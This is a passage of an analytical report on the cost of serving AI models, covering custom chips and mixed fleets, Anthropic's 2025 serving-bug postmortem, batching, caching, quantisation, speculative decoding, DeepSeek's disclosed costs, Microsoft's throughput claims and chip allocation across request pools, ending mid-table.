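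Microsoft installed its Maia 200 chip in Iowa and Arizona and said on its April 2026 earnings call that the chip gave over 30% more tokens per dollar than the latest chips in its fleet. Microsoft repeated the 30% figure in July, when Maia 200 was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. A 30% gain in tokens per dollar cuts the cost of a token by 23%. But Nadella's prepared remarks on the two calls didn't name the chip used for comparison, the model, the precision or the speed per user, so outsiders can't check the claim. Nadella also announced 40% better performance per watt for Microsoft's own models on Maia 200, again without naming a baseline.

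Some of the 30% may come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, which is still a real saving for Microsoft if the figure includes the cost of designing the chip. A $1 billion design cost would add about 2 cents to each chip-hour if spread over a million chips that run for five years, but about 23 cents if spread over 100,000. This puts Microsoft and Meta at a disadvantage because, according to Epoch AI, they make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. The comparison will also change as Microsoft installs Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios racks. It plans to be among the first cloud providers to do so.

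Meta's MTIA began as a chip for ranking posts and adverts. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Meta also buys from Google. Meta's engineers have helped Google adapt its software for outside customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI use several makes of chip through their cloud providers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. It has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. According to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), OpenAI depended mainly on Microsoft until 2025, when it signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others. OpenAI is also designing its own chip, and Microsoft has rights to the design. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought OpenAI's chip looked more promising than Microsoft's Maia, but that was before Maia 200 went into service.

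### Why operators mix chips

van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, a presentation by Meta and Google engineers, call mixed fleets "the new standard" because training and inference need different things from a chip. Operators also mix chips for price, supply and bargaining power, and because they buy new generations before the old ones wear out. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

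The argument about fit starts from real differences in design. Ironwood's network is a torus, a grid whose edges join up. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours, and messages to more distant chips pass through others. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* describes this layout as cheap and well suited to prefill, in which chips exchange large blocks of data in a regular pattern. Decode needs smaller and more frequent messages, which favour a network of switches that can connect any two chips in about one step. Google seems to agree, since the TPU 8i replaces the torus with a design that cuts the longest route from about 16 steps to 7.

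Measurements support the argument less clearly. Ibarra and colleagues say that in tests of their own that they have yet to publish, the torus often delivered small messages faster than Nvidia's switches. In their cost comparison, precision and serving method mattered at least as much as the chip. Matching chips to workloads also doesn't require buying from several makers, because Google will soon cover training and inference with two chips of its own.

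The evidence is strongest for price. In the 8-bit test, Ironwood was cheaper than both Nvidia chips at most speeds, even with Google's profit on the sale included. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so a company that designs its own chip can save a lot even if the chip is somewhat slower.

Supply is a good reason for AI developers that rent chips to use more than one make, but a weaker one for cloud companies. Anthropic says that running on three platforms gives it the capacity and geographic spread it needs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think OpenAI turned to Oracle partly because Microsoft was building too slowly. Oracle broke ground on its site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and began operating there in September 2025, while the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still unfinished more than two years after construction began. Both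 developers gained access to other companies' buildings and power as well as their chips. Microsoft has been short of space and power for its chips, and buying another make can't solve that problem. A second make also doesn't protect against trouble at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces chips for both Google and Nvidia.

There is little direct evidence on bargaining power. Nvidia's margin was still about 75% in November 2025, although Google had been using TPUs for a decade. However, Google had only just started selling them to outsiders, and an average margin can hide discounts to individual buyers. Nvidia has a lot of room to cut prices. In Bernstein's estimate for the new Rubin racks, chips and servers account for roughly 60% of the hourly cost, including interest. If that share were the same for the B200, Nvidia could match Ironwood at 100 tokens a second by cutting the server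 price by about 30%. If the whole server were Nvidia's product, its margin would then fall from 75% to about 64%. A buyer that could credibly threaten to switch to TPUs might therefore get a lower price from Nvidia without installing any.

Much of the mix in a fleet comes from buying chips over several years, so even an operator that bought only from Nvidia would own several generations. Suppose the output per dollar of new chips doubles every year. A company that spends $5 billion in the first year gets 5 units of capacity. If it instead spends $1 billion a year for five years, it starts with 1 unit but ends with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31, spread over five generations of chip. Most of that capacity arrives in the later years, so operators with unmet demand also buy heavily now.

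### What mixing costs

Every additional make of chip needs its own low-level software, including kernels. A kernel is a small program that tells the chip how to perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. On Amazon's Trainium chips, the programmer decides which of four kinds of circuit does each part of the work and when data moves between the large main memory and the small, fast memory next to the circuits. Programmers write Trainium kernels in Amazon's language, NKI, and to reuse a kernel written for Nvidia's chips, they have to rewrite it in NKI.

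Well-tuned kernels can matter as much as the choice of chip. *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood* (Liang, Goel and Singh) describes how better kernels, scheduling and division of the model raised throughput by up to 48%. A buyer that skipped such work on a similar model could lose nearly all of the 50% advantage over the B200. On an older TPU, tuning vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, raised throughput 3.6-fold for a small Llama model and 2.1-fold for a larger one.

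Whether this work pays off depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a team of 20 engineers costs $10 million a year, and moving from the B200 to Ironwood saves 4.1 cents per million tokens, as it did at 100 tokens a second per user. The company has to serve about 244 trillion tokens a year to cover the team's cost, enough to keep about 4,200 Ironwoods fully busy. Anthropic has committed to more than 200 times as many TPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical GPU buyer's needs at 64 to 8,000 chips, so most of them would do better to stick to one make of chip or use software that someone else has tuned.

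Spare parts cost much less, at least in a large fleet. Suppose an operator expects 100 chips to fail before the next delivery of replacements. The actual number typically differs from that by about 10, so a cautious operator keeps 120 spares. With four makes of chip and 25 expected failures for each, the number typically differs by about 5 per make, so the operator needs 35 spares of each, or 140 in total. The 20 extra chips add little to the cost of a fleet of tens of thousands.

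A customer that depends on one cloud may pay more. Only Amazon offers Trainium and only Microsoft offers Maia, while many clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs. A customer that has tuned its software for Trainium can't take that work elsewhere if Amazon raises its prices or runs short of chips. Buying TPUs outright, as Anthropic has done, protects the buyer against a rise in rent, but the buyer still needs Google for the next generation. Running on several platforms reduces the dependence, but the developer has to tune and test its models for each one.

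### Making software easier to move

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta started, and PyTorch has long been easiest to run on Nvidia GPUs. In 2020, Google released a way to run it on TPUs, but developers had to change their code and often wait a long time while a compiler translated their code into instructions for the chip. A later approach translated PyTorch operations into JAX, Google's own framework, which added another layer where errors could occur.

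TorchTPU lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Google began the project in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and made it open source in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) says a developer can move a model to a TPU by changing "cuda", the name for an Nvidia device, to "tpu" in the code. TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, and the 5,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face run on it without further changes.

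Running a model cheaply is harder than just getting it to run, though. Simpson says the one-word change can't deliver peak speed, because developers often choose a model's dimensions to suit GPUs. Ironwood multiplies numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 cells and fills any unused cells with zeros. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, works on lists of numbers, and the developer chooses their length. If the length is 64, as in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, the two main multiplications in attention can use at most a quarter of the grid. A GPU works in smaller blocks, so it wastes almost none of its capacity. The loss should matter most in prefill, since decode leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle anyway.

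In *TorchTPU*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) advise developers to use lengths of 128 or 256 instead. A company designing a new model can do this, but an operator serving someone else's model would have to retrain it or write special kernels. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks to prepare, while one whose dimensions don't needs new kernels before it can match a GPU. TorchTPU can't remove the need for hand-written kernels, but it can reuse many of those engineers wrote for the older software.

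Google's performance figures are its own claims. It tested the system on up to 8,000 Ironwoods and reached 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed in a training test, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That test used an 8-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards, and it doesn't show how well the system serves users. The article also reports that Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI company, more than quadrupled its inference throughput, without identifying the system it used before.

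Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), also announced native PyTorch software, TorchNeuron, in December 2025, when it was still in private testing. AWS (2026) opened it to public testing on 19 October 2026, a day before the TorchTPU announcement. In August, AWS (2026) had also released instructions that let an AI coding agent move Hugging Face models to its chips. If agents become good at writing kernels as well, the cost of supporting another make of chip could fall much further.

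For now, these tools reduce the work of trying a chip more than the work of running it at full efficiency. That still helps buyers, because a company that can test its own model on a TPU in a few days can more convincingly threaten to leave Nvidia.

### How mixing went wrong at Anthropic

Even well-tuned software can give slightly different results on different chips. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, and each type may round them differently or add them in its own order. If two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Engineers therefore can't require identical answers from every platform. When answers differ, they have to decide whether the cause is harmless rounding or a fault.

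In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company aims for the same quality on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, so it has to check every infrastructure change across all platforms and configurations. With four models, three platforms and two server configurations, for example, it would have 24 combinations to check, compared with 8 on a single platform.

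The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

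This fault came from a mixture of server configurations and could have happened in a fleet with only one make of chip. The other two were specific to TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some generated code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

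The third fault traces back to a problem that Anthropic found in December 2024 and fixed with a workaround. The company's models calculated the probabilities of the next token with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4102 and 0.4098, the first is ahead at 32 bits, but both round to 0.41016 at 16 bits. Steps could therefore disagree about which token was most likely, and sometimes that token disappeared from the list of candidates altogether.

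In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens without sorting the whole list. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

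Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because they were too noisy. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions on a 1,000-question test right, chance alone moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points from one set of questions to another. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers the score by about 0.6 points. The test would need roughly 16,000 questions to distinguish that drop from chance, and more if the model often recovers from its mistakes, as Anthropic says Claude does.

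The mix of platforms also made user reports confusing. The faults had different symptoms and affected each platform at a different rate, so some customers complained while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's cloud, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and neither of the TPU faults reached customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The mixed fleet limited the damage but made the faults harder to find. Anthropic's privacy rules, which restrict engineers' access to conversations, slowed the search further.

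In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic declared the incident over on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. It said it would build more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such tests work best when engineers run them on each group of servers separately, because a fault that affects 0.8% of all requests may affect every request on one group. Anthropic also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact search and moved more operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency on its TPUs.

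## Getting more tokens from each chip

The number of tokens a chip produces depends on the serving software as well as the hardware. Engineers usually start by sharing one chip among many users, and the largest operators eventually split one model across a hundred or more chips. Many of the methods use the same arithmetic circuits that would otherwise sit idle during decode, so each method reduces the gain available from the next.

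### Batching many users together

Batching means running many users' requests through the model at the same time, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. In the earlier example, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds for each user's token. If conversations are short, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 143 users. Beyond that, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without producing more tokens per second.

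Early serving programs started a batch of requests together and waited for the longest answer to finish before starting the next batch. If four answers are 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens long, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and produces 1,600 tokens, though it had room for 4,000. Continuous batching fills each place with a waiting request as soon as an answer ends. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in a system called Orca, which had 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same latency on a model with 175 billion weights. Operators can't expect such a gain today, because the standard serving programs already use continuous batching.

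Continuous batching can cause delays when a long prompt arrives. On the example chip, a 100,000-token prompt needs at least 14 seconds of arithmetic, during which everyone else's answers would pause. Most systems therefore split long prompts into pieces and process one piece per step. With 500-token pieces, each step takes up to 70 milliseconds longer, and the user who sent the long prompt waits longer for the first token.

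The batch also changes size from step to step, which conflicts with CUDA graphs, another common optimisation. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU instructions that the chip can replay without waiting for the main processor to issue each one. Engineers record graphs only for certain batch sizes, so a batch of 33 requests may run in a graph built for 64, with padding in the 31 empty places. In their paper on *Frontier*, a simulator of serving systems, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that on real chips the graphs cut the time per output token by 32–47%, even though padding added 23–46% to the number of tokens processed in decode.

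### Fitting more conversations into memory

Before 2023, serving programs typically reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each conversation's KV cache, large enough for the longest answer allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20–38% of this memory held actual tokens in the systems they examined. Their program, vLLM, divides the memory into small blocks and gives a conversation another block only when the last one is full. This multiplied throughput by two to four at the same latency.

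Suppose the example chip has 160 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 90 for caches. If the software reserves room for 32,000 tokens per conversation, only 17 conversations fit. If the conversations are actually 8,000 tokens long, paged memory can fit 70. Output then rises from about 650 tokens a second to 1,530, but each user's speed drops from 38 tokens a second to 22.

Paged memory lets the software admit more conversations than it can finish, though it doesn't change the answers. If the blocks run out, the software has to pause a conversation and rebuild its cache later, and the user sees the answer stall. Operators can also overestimate the space for caches, because many planning tools assume that all memory not holding weights is free for them, although the serving program needs some of it for other purposes. For the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, Feng and colleagues found that this assumption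 overstated cache space by 27% and decode throughput by 32%.

### Reusing the beginning of a prompt

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache for text that several requests begin with, such as a company chatbot's hidden instructions, so the chip can skip that part of prefill. The match must begin at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. An application that puts the current time at the top of its prompt therefore gets almost nothing from the cache, a problem it can mostly avoid by moving the time to the end.

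The savings depend on the type of work. When Feng and colleagues replayed a set of chatbot conversations, the cache hit rate was 37%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported 56% across all users in *Day 6*, its March 2025 description of its production system. Nishball and colleagues found over 90% for their coding agents.

DeepSeek keeps its saved caches on disk, and reading them back takes far less chip time than computing them again. Its V3 model stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 5,000-token prompt is about 350 megabytes. DeepSeek's file system can deliver over 40 gigabytes a second to one machine, so it can load that cache in under 10 milliseconds. Computing the same cache would take more than a second of one chip's time at DeepSeek's production rate.

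Prefix caching shortens the wait for the first token without affecting quality. The operator pays for the storage and has to send each request to a machine that can reach the right cache. Decode doesn't get faster, because the chip still reads the whole cache for every token it generates.

### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8, a form of quantisation, doubles the example chip's speed for a single user. The gain is smaller in a large batch of long conversations, because the chip spends most of its time reading caches. With paged memory and 8,000-token conversations, 4-bit weights make room for 97 users instead of 70, but output rises only 39%, from about 1,530 tokens a second to 2,130. To gain more, the operator would also have to store the caches in fewer bits.

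Published comparisons can overstate the benefit of lower precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, running DeepSeek's R1 model at 8 bits on Nvidia's B300 costs $1.00 per million tokens at 78 tokens a second per user. In SemiAnalysis' 4-bit results, the cost on the same chip is $0.13 at 88 tokens a second. Reading half as many bytes can't explain a nearly eightfold difference, so the 4-bit runs probably also used other methods, such as speculative decoding or separate chips for prefill and decode.

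The effect on quality depends on how the developer trained the model. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 at the precision it had used in training, mostly 8 bits for the large multiplications and 16 for the core of attention, so serving them caused no further loss of accuracy. Rounding a finished model to fewer bits usually does reduce accuracy, but a small loss can be worth accepting. If 4-bit weights halved the cost of an attempt and lowered the success rate from 80% to 76%, a finished job would cost 47% less, provided failures were easy to spot.

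### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check a small draft model's guesses all at once, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. It accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one, then adds a token of its own.

If the draft model guesses four tokens and each guess has an 80% chance of being right, one pass of the large model produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 tokens. If the chance is 30%, it produces 1.43. With the right rule for accepting guesses, each possible output is as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't suffer. Leviathan and colleagues, who published the method in 2023, reported that it produced answers two to three times as fast.

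DeepSeek built a similar component into V3 itself. It guesses one extra token, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 80–90% of the guesses are right and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. However, the large model has to do arithmetic on every guess, including the wrong ones. The extra work adds almost no time if the arithmetic circuits are idle, but batching may already be keeping them busy.

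### Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over many chips

Most calculations so far assume that every token uses all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight per token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

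This saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective, because different users' tokens need different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the weight data the chips must read at first grows almost in proportion to the batch size. The table below shows this growth for V3, whose experts take up about 650 gigabytes at 8 bits, assuming the router picks every expert equally often.

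| Users at once | Share of experts in use | Expert weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 18 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 13 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 5 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 0.6 GB |

Going from one user to eight reduces the amount of weight data read per token by only about a tenth. If the model used all its weights for every token, the reduction would be seven eighths. A small installation can therefore be very expensive per token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that a server with eight H100 chips, running a 4-bit version of R1 for 16 users at 20 tokens a second each, costs about $21 per million output tokens. The paper argues for a rival decoding chip, and a well-tuned server can handle far more than 16 users, but small batches do raise the cost per token.

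Expert parallelism solves this by giving each chip a few experts and sending it tokens from users all over the group. For decode, DeepSeek spreads the model over 18 servers, or 144 chips. In each layer that has routed experts, there are 256 of them, and each chip holds two, some of which are spare copies. Judging from DeepSeek's production speeds, each chip handles about 88 users' conversations. The group therefore serves nearly 12,700, which gives each expert about 400 tokens to process at every step.

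Spreading the experts across chips creates a lot of network traffic. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token in a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. A chip sends each of its 88 users' lists to eight experts at one byte per number and gets the results back at two bytes per number, for a total of 15 megabytes. At the 40 gigabytes a second that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives for this kind of exchange, one layer takes about 0.4 milliseconds, and all 58 layers that use experts take 22 milliseconds. Users receive a token roughly every 48 milliseconds, so the network could take up almost half of that time. DeepSeek hides most of the delay by splitting each batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data is travelling.

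The slowest chip also holds up all the others. Some experts are used much more than others, so DeepSeek keeps 32 extra copies of experts and balances the load between chips. An operator also needs enough users to keep such a group of chips busy, which favours large providers.

The approach also works outside DeepSeek. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version that ran on 96 H100s and combined expert parallelism with separate chips for prefill and decode. It produced up to five times as many output tokens as tensor parallelism, the simpler method of splitting every weight table across the chips.

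### Running prefill and decode on separate chips

If the same chips do both prefill and decode, long prompts slow down other users' answers, and the operator has to choose one setup for both phases. With separate groups, each phase can have its own batch size and way of dividing the model. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. Once the prefill group has processed a prompt, it sends the KV cache to the decode group.

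Splitwise and DistServe established the idea in 2023 and 2024. Splitwise, from researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, reported 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, partly from using different kinds of chip for the two phases. DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests within its latency targets, though the gain depends on how strict those targets are.

Feng and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-weight Llama model running on 256 of Nvidia's H800 chips, with a minimum of 50 tokens a second for each user. When the first token could take up to three seconds, separate groups of chips for prefill and decode produced 137,400 tokens a second, against 27,700 when the two phases shared chips. With a half-second limit, the best split moved 32 chips from decode to prefill, and output fell by 27% to 100,700. A third arrangement, which also separates attention from the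 rest of decode, produced 116,200 at either limit. The simulator's average error in throughput was under 4% on 16 real chips, but the researchers didn't check it on 256.

Moving the cache takes time too. At 160 kilobytes per token, a 2,000-token prompt needs a 320-megabyte cache, which a 400-gigabit link carries in about 6 milliseconds. The cache for a 100,000-token prompt takes about a third of a second. Microsoft plans to send these transfers over the same Ethernet network that carries all other traffic between its upcoming Maia 300 chips, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

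### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek has published an unusually complete account of how these methods perform together in its system with real users. The figures cover V3 and R1 for 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, and include free and paid use. A node is a server with eight H800 chips.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Nodes in use | 226.75 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
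| Input tokens served from the cache | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average speed for each user | 20–22 tokens/s |
| Average length of the KV cache | 4,989 tokens |
| Throughput of a node in prefill | about 73,700 tokens/s, including cached tokens |
| Throughput of a node in decode | about 14,800 tokens/s |
| Cost, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token earned R1's list price | $562,027 |

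The figures are consistent, since at these speeds the day's input would occupy about 95 nodes and its output about 131, for a total close to the reported average of 226.75. At $16 an hour per node, a million input tokens cost 6 cents and a million output tokens cost 30 cents. Anthropic's list prices for Opus have the same five-to-one ratio.

Revenue exceeds cost by $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Most companies state their margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 84.5%. DeepSeek called the margin theoretical and, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025), admitted that its real revenue was substantially lower, because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. DeepSeek didn't give its actual revenue, but 15.5% of the theoretical amount would have covered the $87,072 cost.

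That cost is also incomplete. According to Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025), it covers the computing and related expenses of answering requests for one day. It leaves out training, research and most staff. It also counts only nodes that were serving users, because DeepSeek moves spare ones to research and training at night. The disclosure is strong evidence that serving a large model can be cheap, but it provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek makes a profit.

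Results from LMSYS support the throughput figures. Its system processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second per node. Both rates are higher than DeepSeek's, whose input rate without cached tokens is about 32,200, but LMSYS used H100s, which have faster links between the chips in a server, and prompts of only 2,000 tokens. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. Decode nodes alone would cost that much at $2 per chip-hour, so the figure seems to leave out prefill.

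### Why the gains do not multiply

Combining a method that doubles throughput with one that triples it rarely gives a sixfold gain. Batching and speculative decoding, for example, overlap because both use idle arithmetic circuits. The table below assumes the example chip, 500-token conversations and 8-bit weights. The draft model guesses four tokens at a time, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the table ignores the time spent guessing.

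| Users at once | Without speculative decoding | With speculative decoding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 tokens/s | 168 tokens/s | 3.4 times |
| 64 | 2,980 tokens/s | 4,800 tokens/s | 1.6 times |
| 256 | 7,140 tokens/s | 4,800 tokens/s | 0.67 times |

With one user, checking the guessed tokens adds almost no time. With 256 users, the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity, and it does five tokens' worth of work to produce 3.36. Batching alone raises throughput 143-fold, and speculative decoding alone raises it 3.4-fold. Using both raises it 96-fold, which is less than batching alone and far below the roughly 480-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. Operators can avoid this loss by turning off speculative decoding when the batch is large.

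The speedup from using fewer experts per token also depends on how many requests are processed together. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) tested a mixture-of-experts model that normally uses six experts per token. Cutting the number to two, which risks worse answers, raised throughput by 52% with eight simultaneous requests but by only 8% with 256, because tokens from other users' requests still used most of the experts in the larger batch.

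Making one phase more efficient also has a limited effect on the whole service. Without its cache, DeepSeek would have computed 608 billion input tokens instead of 266 billion, about 2.3 times as many. Prefill would have needed about 218 nodes instead of 95, but decode would still have needed 131. The total would have been about 350 nodes instead of 226, so the cache's 2.3-fold gain in prefill was a 1.5-fold gain overall.

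Speeding up the chip can also move the delay somewhere else. When LMSYS (2026) added speculative decoding for DeepSeek's V4 model, preparing the bookkeeping data for each pass became the bottleneck, so LMSYS engineers had to move that work into the recorded graphs.

Simple formulas can overestimate or underestimate performance. Feng and colleagues tested a formula that treats speculative decoding as an average speed-up. On four of five batches in which the large model rejected many guesses, the formula predicted a slowdown, but the real system ran faster. Operators therefore have to test combinations of methods, and trying 100 settings on 64 H100s can cost up to $180,000. Feng and colleagues say that most teams keep cautious defaults instead and get only a third to a fifth of the throughput they could.

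### Microsoft's throughput claims

Microsoft has reported a gain in throughput on every quarterly call since October 2025, each time for a somewhat different workload.

| Call | Stated gain | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 30% | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, per chip |
| January 2026 | 50% | OpenAI models behind the Copilots |
| April 2026 | 40% | The most-used models across Copilot |
| July 2026 | Fourfold | Copilot workloads, "since the start of the year" |
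| October 2026 | Over 50% | Copilot workloads, compared with the previous quarter |

Converge Digest reported the October 2025 figure, and the latest one comes from Huang's *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. Microsoft described the January workload as one of its largest and credited the April gain to software and hardware work.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft measured the fourfold gain from January 2026 or from July 2025, the start of the financial year that the July call covered. July 2025 seems more likely. The three earlier gains multiply to 2.7, which would leave a more ordinary factor of 1.5 for the last quarter. If Microsoft meant January, the 40% gain reported in April would leave a factor of 2.9 to explain in little more than a quarter. The claims cover different workloads, so multiplying them is only a rough check.

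A fourfold gain is plausible because software for a new model often starts out very slow. SemiAnalysis advertised a 100-fold improvement within 26 days of DeepSeek V4's release, and its *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) explains that thousands of hours of engineering went into tuning the software. The size of a gain therefore depends heavily on the starting point, which Microsoft hasn't disclosed.

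Microsoft also hasn't said which chips, precision, prompt lengths or speed per user the figures refer to, or whether they include cached tokens. DeepSeek's prefill throughput is 73,700 tokens a second with cached tokens and 32,200 without, so a company could more than double its reported figure by including them. Microsoft said in July that it had cut Copilot's latency by 25% in a quarter, though it didn't define latency either. That makes it less likely that the gain came from making users wait longer.

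The models may also have changed. Millward reported that by October, 90% of Copilot queries used a mode that chooses a model for each task. Microsoft says that switching to its own small voice model cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365, its business software, by 89%. That is equivalent to doing about nine times as much work per dollar of chip time, and it doesn't require better serving software. Such a switch saves money, but it counts as an efficiency gain only if the answers are as good.

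The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business fell from 67% to 65% between the January and July earnings calls. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said efficiency gains had offset only part of the cost of AI investment and rising use. The margin covers far more than Copilot, so its fall doesn't show whether a fourfold gain there is real.

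## Assigning requests to different kinds of chip

An operator with several kinds of chip has to decide which requests each kind will serve. A chip that handles short prompts cheaply may be expensive for long ones, so a good assignment can lower the cost of a token even if the chips stay the same. Researchers have reported savings of up to 82%, but most of the large figures come from simulations, and some compare against an unusually wasteful fleet.

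### The allocation problem

The operator sorts requests into classes, such as short and long prompts, and looks for the cheapest set of chips that can serve them all. In symbols:

- c(i) is the hourly cost of one chip of type i, and N(i) is the number of such chips available.
- d(j) is the number of requests of class j that arrive per second.
- r(i, j) is the number of class j requests that one chip of type i can serve per second within the latency target.
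- x(i, j) is the number of type i chips that serve class j, which the operator chooses.

The operator minimises the sum of c(i) × x(i, j) over all types and classes. For each class, the sum of r(i, j) × x(i, j) must be at least d(j), so that the fleet meets demand. For each type, the sum of x(i, j) can't exceed N(i). If a type of chip is too slow to meet the latency target for class j, its r(i, j) is zero, so adding more of those chips doesn't help meet that class's demand.

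Suppose chip A costs $4 an hour and serves 20 short or 5 long requests a second, while chip B costs $2 and serves 12 short or 1 long. The operator expects 120 short and 20 long requests a second.

| Fleet | Chips for short requests | Chips for long requests | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 6 A | 4 A | $40 |
| Only B | 10 B | 20 B | $60 |
| B for short, A for long | 10 B | 4 A | $36 |
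| The best fleet with only five B chips | 5 B and 3 A | 4 A | $38 |

Chip A costs twice as much as chip B. It serves five times as many long requests, so it is cheaper for those, but only 1.67 times as many short ones, so B is cheaper for them. If B cost more than $2.40 an hour, A would be cheaper for both. Rounding also matters when there are few chips. With four B chips or fewer, the cheapest fleet costs $40, so mixing the two chips saves no money.

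This line of research started with Mélange, a system that Griggs and colleagues published in 2024. It treated requests as items to pack into chips of different sizes and prices. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *inference-fleet-sim* that Mélange cut costs by up to 77% compared with using a single type of chip, but didn't model queues or separate pools. In practice, r also varies, depending on how many users share the chip, how the operator splits the model and which other requests are waiting.

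### Pools for short and long prompts

In the simplest design, which works even with identical chips, the operator sets up one pool for short conversations and another for long ones, and assigns each request by length. *FleetOpt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the savings for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Nvidia's A100, a chip one generation older than the H100. In its calculation, a chip set up for conversations of up to 64,000 tokens can handle 16 at once, and one set up for up to 8,000 can handle 128. A request just over 8,000 tokens therefore takes up eight times as much capacity as one just under. To avoid this, FleetOpt can shorten prompts that are slightly too long by removing their less important sentences.

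The table shows the chips needed for 1,000 requests a second. The first two rows use public records of real traffic, and the third uses synthetic traffic.

| Traffic | One pool | Two pools | Two pools and shortened prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, 2023 | 284 | 174 (39% fewer) | 50 (82% fewer) |
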